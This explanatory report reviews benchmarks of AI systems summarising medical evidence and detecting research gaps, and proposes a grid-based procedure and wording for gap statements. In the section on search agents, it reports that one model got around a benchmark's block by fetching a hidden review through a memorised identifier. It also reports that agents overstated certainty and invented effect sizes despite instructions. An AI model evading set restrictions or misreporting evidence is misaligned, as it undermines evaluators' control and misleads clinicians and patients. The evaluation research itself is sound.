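A second limit, which matters more for evidence gaps, is that Polzak and colleagues left out reviews that had found no eligible studies. Even the "insufficient data" questions come with papers that compare the right treatments but don't report the outcome, or report the outcome but use a different comparator. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model detects that the available studies don't answer the question, but not how it responds when there are no studies, as when a reader asks about a group that nobody has studied.

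### Other tests of conclusions

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, gave models the abstracts behind 81 meta-analyses and had a panel of three models score the resulting conclusions from 0 to 5. One judge, o4-mini, was also among the models tested. With exactly the right abstracts, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 3.16, compared with 2.90 without any abstracts. The benchmark includes only meta-analyses whose conclusions could be inferred from the abstracts, as judged by a model, so it leaves out many of the cases in which the evidence available to the model is insufficient.

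Ha and colleagues then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All the models wrote conclusions that followed the false claims, and their scores fell to about 1. This isn't obviously a failure, since Zahraei and colleagues criticised models for the opposite habit of silently changing claims they disagreed with. A good answer would report what the abstracts claim and warn that they contradict other evidence.

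Models may also do worse on questions that attract less attention. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 correctly answered about 90% of questions on structured guideline recommendations, but only 60% to 70% of those on systematic reviews. Each doubling of a review's citation count was associated with about 30% higher odds of a correct answer. At that rate, a model that answered half the questions correctly for reviews with 10 citations would answer 79% correctly for reviews with 320. Reviews of neglected groups are probably among the less cited.

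### Newer models that search for themselves

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and add new ones every month. The AI systems being tested search the web and write a paragraph to answer each question. A model splits that paragraph into single statements and compares them with the review. Precision is the share of these statements that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the reviewers' statements that the answer covers. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, and a copy of the reviewers' conclusion scores 0.95.

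The main test used questions from 268 recent reviews. OpenAI's o3 deep research system scored 0.508 when it could find the review behind a question, and 0.337 when Jung and colleagues blocked Cochrane reviews and everything published after that review. DeepSeek V4 Pro once got around the filter by using a memorised identifier to fetch a review from another database.

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. In September 2026, seven of them answered questions from 185 reviews without access to the original reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to five questions, which is too few to show whether it declines to answer when the evidence is thin.

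These scores are low partly because the measure is strict. The reviewers' conclusions contain about ten statements each, while the systems often wrote 30 or more, and a statement that the review doesn't mention lowers precision even if it is true. F1 also treats a remark about certainty as one statement among many, so it doesn't measure how often a system overstates thin evidence.

In 18 of 20 logs examined closely, the system made errors when combining what it had found. These included overstating the certainty of evidence that the reviewers had called very uncertain, and giving effect sizes that appeared in none of the retrieved sources. The systems had explicit instructions to say when evidence was limited, low quality or inconsistent.

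### Google's AI answers and OpenEvidence

Jung and colleagues asked the same 268 questions of three products that the public or doctors already use, without blocking the reviews. OpenEvidence is a question-answering service for clinicians.

| Product | F1 | Reviewers' statements covered | Answers with at least one contradiction | Statements that contradict the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | 52% | 51% | 3.0% |
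| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | 34% | 56% | 5.5% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.361 | 35% | 59% | 6.2% |

The last two columns describe the same errors, but the first of them looks much worse. An OpenEvidence answer contains about 28 statements. If each had a 3% chance of contradicting the review, 57% of answers would contain at least one contradiction, which is close to the observed share. Contradictions also vary in seriousness. The guidelines for the doctors who helped validate the scoring counted as contradictions both claims that reverse the review and claims that overstate or overgeneralize it.

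Even the best product left out nearly half of what the reviewers considered necessary to answer the question. These omissions may matter more to readers from understudied groups.

### Certainty levels and the words that go with them

Tests so far have mostly measured whether a system gets the finding right. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) also scores GRADE certainty, using 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four models with downloadable weights, all running on one laptop, searched PubMed and a similar database, then reported the effect, its certainty level and the harms. A fifth model marked the answers.

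The four models usually found the new review, and their certainty rating was more than one level away from the reviewers' in only 2% to 4% of runs. Being within one level is a lenient standard, though. The reviewers rated 12 findings as high certainty, 23 as moderate and 20 as low, so a program that always answered "moderate" would meet it on 55 of the 65 questions.

The models did worse at matching their wording to the level of certainty. The scoring rules call for a plain statement when certainty is high, "probably" or "likely" when it is moderate, "may" or "might" when it is low, and "very uncertain" when it is very low.

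| Reviewers' certainty | Questions | Runs with wording that didn't match |
|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 10% |
| Moderate | 23 | 29% |
| Low | 20 | 48% |
| Very low | 9 | 5% |

Among the answers with mismatched wording, 78% were too strong. Many of these stated without qualification that a treatment made little or no difference when the evidence for that was of low certainty. Physicians haven't yet checked the scoring rules, and Gumus leaves it to them to decide whether such statements should lose the mark.

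The 5% for very low certainty probably reflects copying rather than an ability to recognise thin evidence. A model that can open the review only has to repeat that the evidence is very uncertain, and that phrase is harder to leave out than a "may". In MedEvidence, models had to work out the uncertainty from the studies themselves, and they did worst on questions where the evidence was very uncertain.

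GRADE's separate reasons for lowering a rating have been tested much less. When an abstract states the reviewers' reasons, Gumus checks whether an answer gives one of them, but it doesn't score indirectness separately. The scoring rules also allow for a caveat about subgroups, dose, follow-up or applicability, but it won't count until physicians have confirmed it. No published test seems to measure how well models rate indirectness. The closest is the PRECIS-2 comparison, in which older models did little better than chance at judging how closely a trial resembled ordinary care.

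### When the review is out of reach

Gumus repeated 40 of the questions, hiding Cochrane reviews and anything dated after the review's search date. Average scores fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57. In 43 of the 160 runs, the model never answered and kept trying new searches until it reached the message limit, with a median of 22 searches and only three requests to open abstracts.

None of the submitted answers was a refusal, even on sensitive subjects such as emergency contraception and medical cannabis. This suggests that the systems were not overly cautious, but refusing to discuss a subject is different from saying that the evidence on it is thin. Only one of the 65 questions had "insufficient" as its correct answer, so this benchmark, like MedEvidence, hardly tests whether systems recognise a complete lack of evidence.

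An AI assistant read 28 of the answers that models wrote without the review. Of the 17 that failed, ten claimed less certainty than the reviewers had and two claimed more. Of the 11 that passed, seven claimed too much certainty and one too little. Overall, the two errors were about equally common, with 11 answers claiming too little certainty and nine too much, but the sample was deliberately chosen to include many low-scoring answers.

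The 11 cautious answers were reasonable given the little evidence the model could find. In each, the model reported that evidence accurately but lost marks because the reviewers had found more.

Relying on an old review can also make an answer too cautious. In one run with no sources blocked, a model read a 2020 Cochrane review that was marked in its record as replaced by newer reviews. The model didn't look for them and reported low certainty, whereas the current review reports high-certainty evidence of no difference.

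### How reliable are the experts?

All these tests mark models against reviewers' conclusions, and experts often disagree. The three clinicians who answered the MedEvidence questions had a multi-rater kappa of only 0.43, although at least one of them got each question right. Two doctors checked statements against Cochrane reviews for Jung and colleagues, and they gave the same verdict on 69% of the statements. Some of their disagreements were about hedged wording. When a statement said that extra rehabilitation after a stroke "may" help, one doctor accepted it because the wording was cautious, and the other found nothing in the source to support it.

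Risk-of-bias ratings, which feed into GRADE, are also inconsistent, even among experts, according to Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* puts agreement between human reviewers at about 80% in the better studies and far lower in some others.

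A model's score depends on whose judgement it is compared with. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Claude's ratings for selective reporting matched those of the study's own reviewers 94% of the time and those of the Cochrane reviewers 74% of the time.

In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, models were less accurate than people overall but also stricter, and some of the disagreements may be cases where people were too lenient. The models often compared real studies with an ideal design that nobody could carry out.

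Reviews can also be wrong or out of date. Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to find eligible studies that Cochrane reviewers had probably missed. In Gumus's benchmark, 29 questions come from reviews with a comparable earlier version, and in 11 of these the main conclusion changed between versions.

MedEvidence's own answer for the cholera review is doubtful. According to the answer key, Dukoral lowers the risk of cholera over two years "with or without a booster dose". DeepSeek V3 compared the wrong groups and answered "higher", but its response also included the fact that, in the only two-year trial, two doses gave no protection until people had a booster. A reader deciding whether to get the booster would learn more from DeepSeek V3's response than from the answer key.

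These problems make the scores harder to interpret. If a model scores 62%, some of its errors might be judgement calls on which two experts would differ. But if experts disagreed at random, models would overstate certainty about as often as they understated it. In the runs where the models could find the review, most of the wording errors overstated certainty.

Most of the wording errors in Gumus's test can't be explained by Cochrane reviewers being too cautious and making the models look overconfident by comparison. In 92% of the runs that lost the wording mark, the answer already included an acceptable certainty level. These answers typically rated the evidence low certainty and then described the effect as if it were settled, so a reader could spot the mismatch without consulting an expert.

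## Can AI systems detect gaps in a literature?

To report an evidence gap, a system has to notice that something is missing. Benchmarks of AI conclusions hardly test this skill, because nearly all their questions come with relevant studies. Researchers have tested it on poems, code and doctors' notes, and found that language models are worse at noticing what is missing from a text than at checking what it contains.

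### Why absence is harder to notice

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes proposed on GitHub. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which penalizes both overlooked deletions and lines wrongly listed as missing.

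The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100. It scored 95.4 on number sequences, 87.3 on poems and 30.9 on code. A simple program that compares the two texts could do the task. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing.

The models were much better at spotting additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter books instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Scores on the deletion task were 56.9% lower on average.

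Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism most language models use to draw on their context. Attention compares each piece of text with the "keys" of the other pieces and takes information from the best matches. A deleted line has no key, so nothing can match it. To test this, the researchers marked each deletion with either the words "missing line" or a row of underlines. The markers raised three models' scores by 35.7% on average. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, went from 35.5 to 52.1 with the "missing line" marker.

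The improvement fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

Later results suggest that attention makes the task harder but not impossible. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco et al., 2026) reran the test with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, which scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences, but only 44.7 on code with the original prompts and 23.4 with prompts based on a formal description of the task. Scores for models from late 2026 don't seem to have been published.

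Fu and colleagues point out that even a perfect score wouldn't show that models can handle missing information in general, because models see the complete original during the test. Nobody has a complete version of a scientific literature to use for that comparison.

### Listing what should be there

Doctors' notes are a closer test, because the checker has no complete note to compare with. AI scribes write these notes from recorded consultations, and developers often use a second model, called a judge, to check them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) either removed a fact from an accurate note or added or altered one. They measured how often a judge with the transcript scored the flawed note below the accurate one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

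Across eight versions of the judge, the figure was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for missing ones. When given each note on its own, the judge that did best on missing facts flagged 8.3% of the notes that had an omission, but also 6.5% of the accurate notes. Rewording the prompt, asking the judge eight times and optimising the prompt with software didn't make the judges usable.

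Turning the question into a checklist led to large improvements, though models still missed most of the omissions. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a model then checks the note for each fact. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single prompt that asked a model to do both steps and allowed it to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

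The list had to consist of specific facts. A method that checked about 62 of them scored 82% on omissions, while a judge that rated general qualities of the note scored 57%. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which evaluates AI systems and uses one of the weaker judges in its own product.

People miss omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. If that holds more widely, people don't share the models' particular weakness at detecting omissions.

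*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when models reviewed answer keys. The models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. They were also better at judging whether a given item belonged in a set than at listing the whole set. That difference almost disappeared for GPT-5.1 when it could reason first and a simple rule defined the set.

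### Gaps that authors write about

A system can also look for gaps by reading what authors say is unknown. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on explicit gaps, which the text signals directly with phrases such as "remains unknown", and implicit gaps, which the reader has to infer. Suppose a compound improves a biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) in mice, but that biomarker is a poor guide to how patients fare. The text then implies that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients.

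| Kind of gap | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 657 statements in 286 paragraphs from biodiversity assessments | Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, 0.83 |
| Explicit | 973 statements from covid-19 papers | GPT-5 was the best single model and found 63.5% |
| Implicit | 212 biomedical paragraphs with the authors' concluding statement hidden | GPT-5 was the best model and inferred 84.4% |
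| Implicit | About two dozen full papers from many sciences | 83.3% of the 18 authors surveyed agreed that GPT-4o's gaps were real |

The 84.4% score reflects lenient grading. A paragraph counted as correct if any of the model's claims matched the hidden statement, so extra claims had no penalty. Another model judged the matches, using a fairly low threshold. GPT-5 also needed three worked examples, and without them its answers became vague or unsupported. The smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, scored 31% and 23%.

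The survey of authors shows that a real gap isn't always useful. Only 56% of responses expressed full agreement that the questions were still open. The authors rejected 35% of the studies GPT-4o proposed, mainly because the studies weren't feasible.

All of these gaps leave some trace in the text, but others may not. If 24 trials enrolled only adults and none mentions children, there may be no sentence for a model to find. Authors' statements about gaps also go out of date. "No trial has studied children" may be true when written and false a year later.

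### From missing text to empty cells

None of these tests measured whether a model can find unstudied groups in a literature, so any conclusion about that task is an inference. The most useful inference is that a system should fill in a fixed grid instead of answering an open question such as "Is anyone missing?" The grid has a cell for every combination of categories, so an unstudied group appears as an empty cell, which a simple program can find.

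A grid cell serves the same purpose as the marker in AbsenceBench. Fu and colleagues could place their markers only because they had made the deletions themselves. A grid doesn't require anyone to know where the gaps are, because its categories come from the people the reader cares about. A program can also generate every combination of categories, so the model doesn't have to list them from memory.

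Evidence gap maps already let funders see at a glance where studies cluster and where there are none. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds and reviews studies of development programmes, developed the format around 2010.

Mapping a literature by hand can take months. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, describe quicker maps made with AI, which they used to help England's health department decide what reviews to commission. A person and a model screen the same sample of perhaps 100 records, and if they agree well enough, the model screens the rest. For a map on vaping, a MEDLINE search returned about 14,000 records, and the model classed more than 1,200 as dealing with health effects. Officials had asked about administrative uses of AI in primary care for another map,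 which showed that the literature on clinical uses was at least ten times as large.

These case studies did not test accuracy. Hollands and colleagues say that a map of unknown accuracy is suitable for exploring a topic but not for identifying genuine research gaps when commissioning new studies. A good overall score can hide poor performance on a particular kind of paper, such as one that uses another discipline's vocabulary. Hollands and colleagues recommend checking important apparent gaps with targeted searches or by hand.

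The best accuracy figures are for screening. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models on three materials science topics, using 200 to 440 hand-labelled records per topic. Seven models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 0.90 on every topic. They estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol could screen 10,000 records in about four minutes for $41. They also used a model to extract details from full papers on machine learning in concrete research, and used the results to show which directions researchers had neglected.

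### A procedure for finding gaps

The steps below combine this work with the practices of systematic reviewers. Researchers have tested several parts of the procedure, but nobody seems to have tested all of it together.

1. Define the target population. Write down whom the result is for and roughly what share of them falls into each category, using a census or disease statistics.
2. Fix the grid before reading the studies. Choose categories that matter to the target population or could change the effect. If the categories came from the studies, a group that no study mentions would have no row.
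3. Extract each study's population and conditions, with a quotation to support each entry. A program can check that the quotation really appears in the paper.
4. Record "not included" and "not reported" separately. "Not included" needs a quotation, such as an upper age limit. "Not reported" can't have one, so the system should look again in the tables and supplements before using it. One of the methods that Fox and colleagues tested takes a similar second look at every fact it first marks as absent. Studies that included a group but gave no separate result for it need their own code.
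5. Count the studies and the participants in each cell. This is a job for ordinary software, not a language model.
6. Compare the counts with the target population.
7. Search again for each empty cell, using terms for that group and sources the first search didn't cover, such as trial registers and databases in other languages.
8. Label what remains according to the reason it is empty.

### The procedure on 24 invented studies

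Suppose an international buyer is deciding whether to supply a new asthma inhaler and wants to know whether it prevents serious attacks. The buyer's search finds 24 studies with 10,800 participants, and each study was confined to countries of one income level. The buyer chooses a grid with participants' age on one axis and country income on the other.

The table counts only results reported separately by age group, which nineteen of the studies give. One of these studies appears in two cells because it reports two age groups. Three others enrolled adults of all ages but published only one overall result, and two don't give the participants' ages. The percentages are each cell's share of the target population.

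| Age | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 3 studies, 900 people (5% of target) | 1 study, 150 people (18%) | None (10%) |
| 18–64 | 10 studies, 6,100 people (12%) | 4 studies, 1,600 people (30%) | 1 study, 120 people (8%) |
| 65 and over | 1 study, 100 people (5%) | None (10%) | None (2%) |

Middle- and low-income countries have 78% of the target population but only 25% of participants. That is a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.32, below the 0.8 that auditors usually treat as adequate.

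The largest shortfall is in a cell that already contains a study. Children in middle-income countries are 18% of the target population but fewer than 2% of the participants with a separate result. If a fifth of untreated children have a serious attack and the inhaler halves that risk, the benefit is 10 percentage points. A study of 150 children would typically give a 95% confidence interval from a harm of about 1 point to a benefit of about 21, so the cell is still an evidence gap.

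The three empty cells look identical in the table, but the codes and the second search separate them.

| Empty cell | Codes from the first reading | What the second search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-income, 65 and over | 5 studies didn't include them, 1 gave no separate result, 1 didn't report ages | Nothing new | Included in at least one study, no separate result |
| Low-income, under 18 | 1 study didn't include them, 1 didn't report ages | A trial with 200 children, published in French | Filled, with 1 study |
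| Low-income, 65 and over | 1 study didn't include them, 1 didn't report ages | A register entry showing that the study without ages enrolled only people aged 18 to 60 | No study found |

The French trial shows that one gap was in the search, not in the underlying evidence. Data from the studies that included older people in middle-income countries may still be available for a separate analysis. Only the third cell needs a new study. It covers 2% of the buyer's target population, so the buyer may reasonably give it low priority, but it is the relevant cell for a 70-year-old with asthma in a low-income country.

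The register entry also moves that study's 180 participants into the cell for 18- to 64-year-olds in low-income countries, bringing it to two studies and 300 people. Without the separate code for "not reported", nobody would have had a reason to look up the study's age limits.

### How gap detection goes wrong

An AI tool can create a false gap by failing to extract a result. In the two-year evaluation of AI systems working under expert oversight, the median completeness of extraction was 92%. If a system missed 8% of results at random, a cell with one study would look empty 8% of the time, and a cell with three studies only 0.05% of the time. Three cells in the inhaler grid depend on a single study each, so there would be a 22% chance that at least one of them wrongly looked empty. The risk may be higher, since that evaluation found lower completeness for studies with several subgroups.

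A tool can also hide a gap by filling a cell that should be empty. For example, it might record a study as covering children because the introduction mentions how common asthma is in children, even though the study enrolled none. In the Spanish plume test, Codex classed 79% of passing mentions as substantial discussions. Requiring the supporting quotation to come from the methods or results section would prevent many of these errors.

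A system can also report too many gaps. Dividing the inhaler grid's nine cells further by two sexes, three lengths of follow-up and four doses would make 216 cells. Even if each of the 24 studies filled four different cells, 120 would be empty, and most of those wouldn't matter to anyone. Models are also prone to false alarms. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the omissions that models wrongly reported in complete answer keys, the models' ability to detect real omissions was barely distinguishable from zero.

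A system can rank the empty cells in the grid by their share of the target population and by whether there is reason to expect a different effect in that group. The second criterion needs care because real differences are hard to detect in small subgroups. Low-ranked cells should therefore stay in the full grid, even if the system leaves them out of a short answer.

The hardest error to catch is a grid that leaves out the dimension that matters. When the omicron variant appeared, a grid of the covid-19 antibody trials by age and sex would have looked as full as before. The empty cells would have been in a column for the variant, which a grid drawn up earlier wouldn't have had. Broad categories can also hide gaps. If the 100 older people in the inhaler trials were all under 75, the cell for "65 and over" would be filled even though the trials included no 80-year-olds.

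Choosing the dimensions is probably also where language models need the most help. No simple rule lists everything that could change an effect, so the task resembles those on which Chen and colleagues found models weakest. Hollands and colleagues report that newer mapping software takes a question in plain English and designs the categories itself. They think it could cut the time needed to minutes if evaluations show it is accurate enough. At that speed, researchers could easily draw several grids for the same question, but they might also accept the first one without trying others.

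People who know the subject can supply dimensions that a model leaves out. In the vaping project, the researchers added nicotine pouches to the products they covered because of discussions with the policy team about borderline records. The studies can also reveal a missing dimension. If results differ widely within a single cell, as they did between the two cholera vaccine trials in Kolkata and Dhaka, a factor missing from the grid may be changing the effect. Adding a dimension then requires coding every study again, including those in full cells.

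## How should an AI research assistant state a gap?

Someone who asks an AI research assistant a question wants an answer in words, not a grid of nine or 216 cells. The assistant has to pick the gap that matters to that reader and state it in a sentence or two.

### What to include

Suppose the trials of the invented treatment enrolled 1,000 people, all under 65, and a 70-year-old asks whether it works. A useful answer covers:

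- who took part (people under 65)
- who is missing (everyone older)
- whether the trials left older people out, didn't report their results, or simply didn't turn up in the search
- why the treatment might work differently for them
- what the reader can still conclude

The third item is the easiest to get wrong because "There is no evidence for older people" could describe any of the situations below, and each needs its own wording.

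| What the assistant has established | What it can write |
|---|---|
| Every trial had an upper age limit of 65 | "The trials excluded people over 65." |
| Older people took part, but no paper gives their results | "About 100 participants were over 65, but the trials published no separate result for them." |
| The papers give a result, but it is very imprecise | "For the 100 participants over 65, the result fits anything from 13 more cases per 100 people to 17 fewer." |
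| The search turned up nothing | "A search of PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov on 3 December found no trial in people over 65. Two papers that might be relevant were behind a paywall." |

An AI research assistant can seldom know that "No trial has studied people over 65" is true, because AI searches miss so many studies.

For the fourth item, Treweek (2024), in *Using PRO EDI in a systematic review*, suggests asking whether people from a given group took part in the studies and, if few or none did, whether there are grounds to believe their outcomes could have been different. His example is a Cochrane review on preventing falls among older people living at home. It had almost no studies from low-income countries, and he judged that this made the evidence less applicable there. It also had no information on trans people, but he didn't count this as a limit because he didn't expect being trans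 to affect falls. Treweek accepts that some readers will disagree with such judgements, which they can only do if the reviewer writes down the reason.

### One sentence, rewritten in stages

Here is the kind of sentence a summary often contains:

"The treatment lowers the risk of the illness."

The first repair is to add the people and put the result in the past tense:

"In trials of people under 65, the treatment lowered the risk of the illness."

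A reader now knows whom the trials covered, but not how much the treatment helped them. The next version adds the size of the effect and its range:

"In trials of people under 65, the treatment cut the risk of the illness from 20% to 10% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 6 to 14 points)."

The range introduces a new problem. It allows only for chance among people under 65, but a 70-year-old could easily read "6 to 14" as the range of benefit they might expect. So the more precise the sentence is about the people in the trials, the more it needs to mention the people who weren't. Suppose the treatment is known to work less well in people with kidney disease. The final version is then:

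"In trials of people under 65, the treatment cut the risk of the illness from 20% to 10% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 6 to 14 percentage points). The trials excluded older people, and the treatment may help them less because more of them have kidney disease."

This takes 46 words instead of eight. A 50-year-old needs only the first sentence, so an assistant that knows the reader's age could stop there. If it doesn't know, it should keep both sentences.

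A health service deciding for a population in which 60% of people are over 65 needs a different answer. The assistant could give it the bounds calculated earlier: "If the treatment's effect on older people is anywhere between raising their risk by 5 points and lowering it by 10, it would lower the average risk in your population by 1 to 10 points." The assistant must include the "if" clause, because without it "1 to 10 points" looks like a result of the trials.

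### Forms that researchers already use

The simplest statement of a gap comes from the researchers who ran the study. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that the discussion section of every empirical paper name and justify the populations of people, situations and stimuli to which its findings should apply. They observed that few psychology papers identified a target population, which left readers to assume the broadest one possible.

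An AI research assistant could quote such a statement instead of working out a finding's limits for itself. But the statement's accuracy depends on how well the authors recognise those limits. If Peters and colleagues are right that scientists overgeneralise without noticing, some authors will sincerely write that they expect their result to hold for everyone.

Systematic reviews usually follow the PRISMA checklist. The 2020 version requires reviewers to describe each included study, summarise the studies behind each synthesis, and discuss the limitations of the evidence. A review can do all of this without mentioning a group that none of its studies included. A 2012 extension for equity-focused reviews also requires reviewers to state how far their findings apply to disadvantaged populations, and to give the evidence and logic behind that judgement.

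GRADE summary tables begin with the population and setting of the available evidence, which can be narrower than those in the review's question. Reviewers can then show a gap by lowering the certainty rating and noting the reason, or by adding a separate row, as they did for the older children in the probiotics table. This works only if they fill in the table carefully. The table for the cholera vaccine Shanchol, for example, listed the wrong comparator for Dhaka.

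The participant table in PRO EDI is the form closest to a gap statement. PRO EDI is a tool developed by the research initiative Trial Forge, Evidence Synthesis Ireland and the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy. Treweek, Devane and colleagues (2026) introduced it to help reviewers assess equity, diversity and inclusion. Many of the table's items come from PROGRESS-Plus, a list of characteristics such as place of residence, education and income that can affect health, according to Trial Forge's *The PRO EDI characteristics of included participants table* (2024). Some items are mandatory, and Trial Forge's *PRO EDI characteristics of included participants table template and detailed guidance* (2024) describes these as a minimum that every review team should adapt to its topic.

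In the summary version, reviewers write down whom they would expect to see in the evidence and then who actually took part. These are some of Treweek's entries for the falls review:

| Characteristic | Whom reviewers would expect | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Mostly people over 65 | Average ages were generally over 70 and often 80 |
| Sex | All sexes | Mostly women, often more than 70% |
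| Ethnicity | A mix that reflects each study's location | Studies gave little or no information |
| Socioeconomic status | People with social and economic disadvantages included | A few studies included them, and most gave little or no information |
| Location | Countries around the world, urban and rural | Almost all high-income countries, with 17 of the 22 studies in just five |

The middle column, like a grid fixed in advance, gives reviewers a reason to write a line about low-income countries. Treweek advises against spending too long on exact percentages because studies describe their participants in many different ways.

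PRO EDI was designed for reviews of randomised trials, although its developers think it could help with other studies. It may also improve the trials themselves. According to Trial Forge's *PRO EDI*, the journal *Trials* was to require it from January 2026 for trial protocols and reports of results. The protocol table covers age, sex, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and location, and investigators must explain why they expect those participants. If they fill it in properly, an assistant will have fewer cells to mark "not reported".

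### Where to put the gap

A gap can go in the main claim, in a table of who took part, beside the certainty rating or in a closing caveat. Treweek's example uses all of these except the main claim. The statement at the top of one of his results tables reads "Home fall-hazard reduction interventions may reduce the rate of falls". Anyone who copies only that line gets a general claim hedged with "may", with no mention of the older women in rich countries.

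The scope would fit in the same line: "In studies mostly of older women in high-income countries, removing hazards at home may have reduced falls by about a quarter. There is little or no evidence from poorer countries." (The rate ratio was 0.74, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.91.) The main claim is the part of a summary that people are most likely to quote and other AI systems are most likely to reuse. It has room for perhaps one gap, which should be the one that bears on the reader's question.

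A certainty rating without a label is a poor way to state a gap. The evidence on removing hazards was rated low because most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias and their results were inconsistent. Neither reason concerns where the studies took place. If the same 12 studies had been flawless and had agreed with one another, the rating could have been high, but the evidence still wouldn't have covered rural areas or poor countries.

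Reviewers can lower the certainty rating for the missing populations or name the population to which their single rating applies. Treweek did the latter, writing beneath the rating that it applied to "Older people (especially women) in urban and high-income settings" and that certainty was probably lower for others. In 2024 the PRO EDI team planned to work with the GRADE Working Group on formal recommendations.

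Treweek tells readers to be cautious about applying the falls evidence to ethnic minorities. This is in some tension with the advice of Guyatt and colleagues, who would not usually lower certainty because of a difference in ethnicity or a moderate difference in age. Treweek notes that ethnicity has been linked to falls mainly through poverty and poor housing. That is a link to people's initial risk, which seldom changes the relative effect. But poor housing could also change the effect itself, for example if tenants aren't allowed to fit handrails. A gap statement that gave this reason would be much more convincing than one that mentioned only ethnicity.

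A table of participants is the best place for the full list of gaps, because it has space for the counts and for the difference between "not included" and "not reported". Many readers will never open the table, so it can't be the only place that mentions the group they asked about.

Caveats at the end of a text are the easiest to write but also the most likely to be lost when somebody shortens it. They suit gaps that matter more to researchers than to the reader. Treweek ends with a separate table of research needs, where he gives priority to studies in low-income countries and says studies with more men would be welcome. He asks for better reporting of ethnicity and socioeconomic status rather than new studies of particular groups, because most of the published studies don't report who took part.

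### What guidance for AI tools requires

The main guidance on AI in evidence synthesis is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Its three papers now cover recommendations for each role, building and evaluating tools, and choosing and using them. More than 30 people from review organisations around the world worked on it. In *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair list what developers should do, including being open about when a tool works best and its limitations. They presented the guidance to a National Academies committee that is updating American standards for systematic reviews. Cochrane also based a November 2026 webinar on it, *Building and evaluating AI tools*, for developers and for review teams that write their own prompts.

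One of Thomas and Hair's slides contains only the words "Summarisation is not synthesis". According to Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, synthesis involves considering whether studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is, and a language model that summarises text does neither. By this account, RAISE treats language models as unacceptable for combining numerical results across studies and advises against using them to summarise or interpret findings across studies. It considers them better suited to describing single elements of one study or putting a human synthesis into plain language. Nested Knowledge sells review software and warns that this is its own interpretation.

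If that reading is right, RAISE would not allow an AI research assistant's ordinary answer in a formal review without a great deal of human work. But RAISE is for people who produce reviews, so it isn't meant for a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug.

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the healthcare research organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence share a position on AI based on RAISE. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng et al., 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigour. Authors remain responsible for the result, and people must oversee the work. Authors must also declare any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, including rating certainty, drafting implications for research and writing plain-language summaries, so they would normally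 need to declare a gap statement drafted by AI.

The declaration covers the tool's name and version, the date, its purpose, the reasons for trusting it, any financial interests, and its limitations. Developers are expected to publish how the tool works, how they tested it, and any biases arising from the data they used. Flemyng and colleagues give two examples, testing only on English-language papers and testing only on open-access papers. Either can make an assistant miss evidence about a group of people. But the statement doesn't mention the people in the underlying studies, so a team could follow it fully and still publish "the treatment lowers risk" without saying who was studied.

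In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng says that review teams choosing a tool should check its purpose, the origin of its training and test data, its performance, its usability and its documentation, and can reject it at any point. For every tool based on a language model, the current recommendation is to "proceed with mitigations", which means checking its output or testing it within the review. There is no agreement yet on how accurate a tool must be. A separate statement from Cochrane's rapid reviews group, *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, also emphasises human oversight and disclosure.

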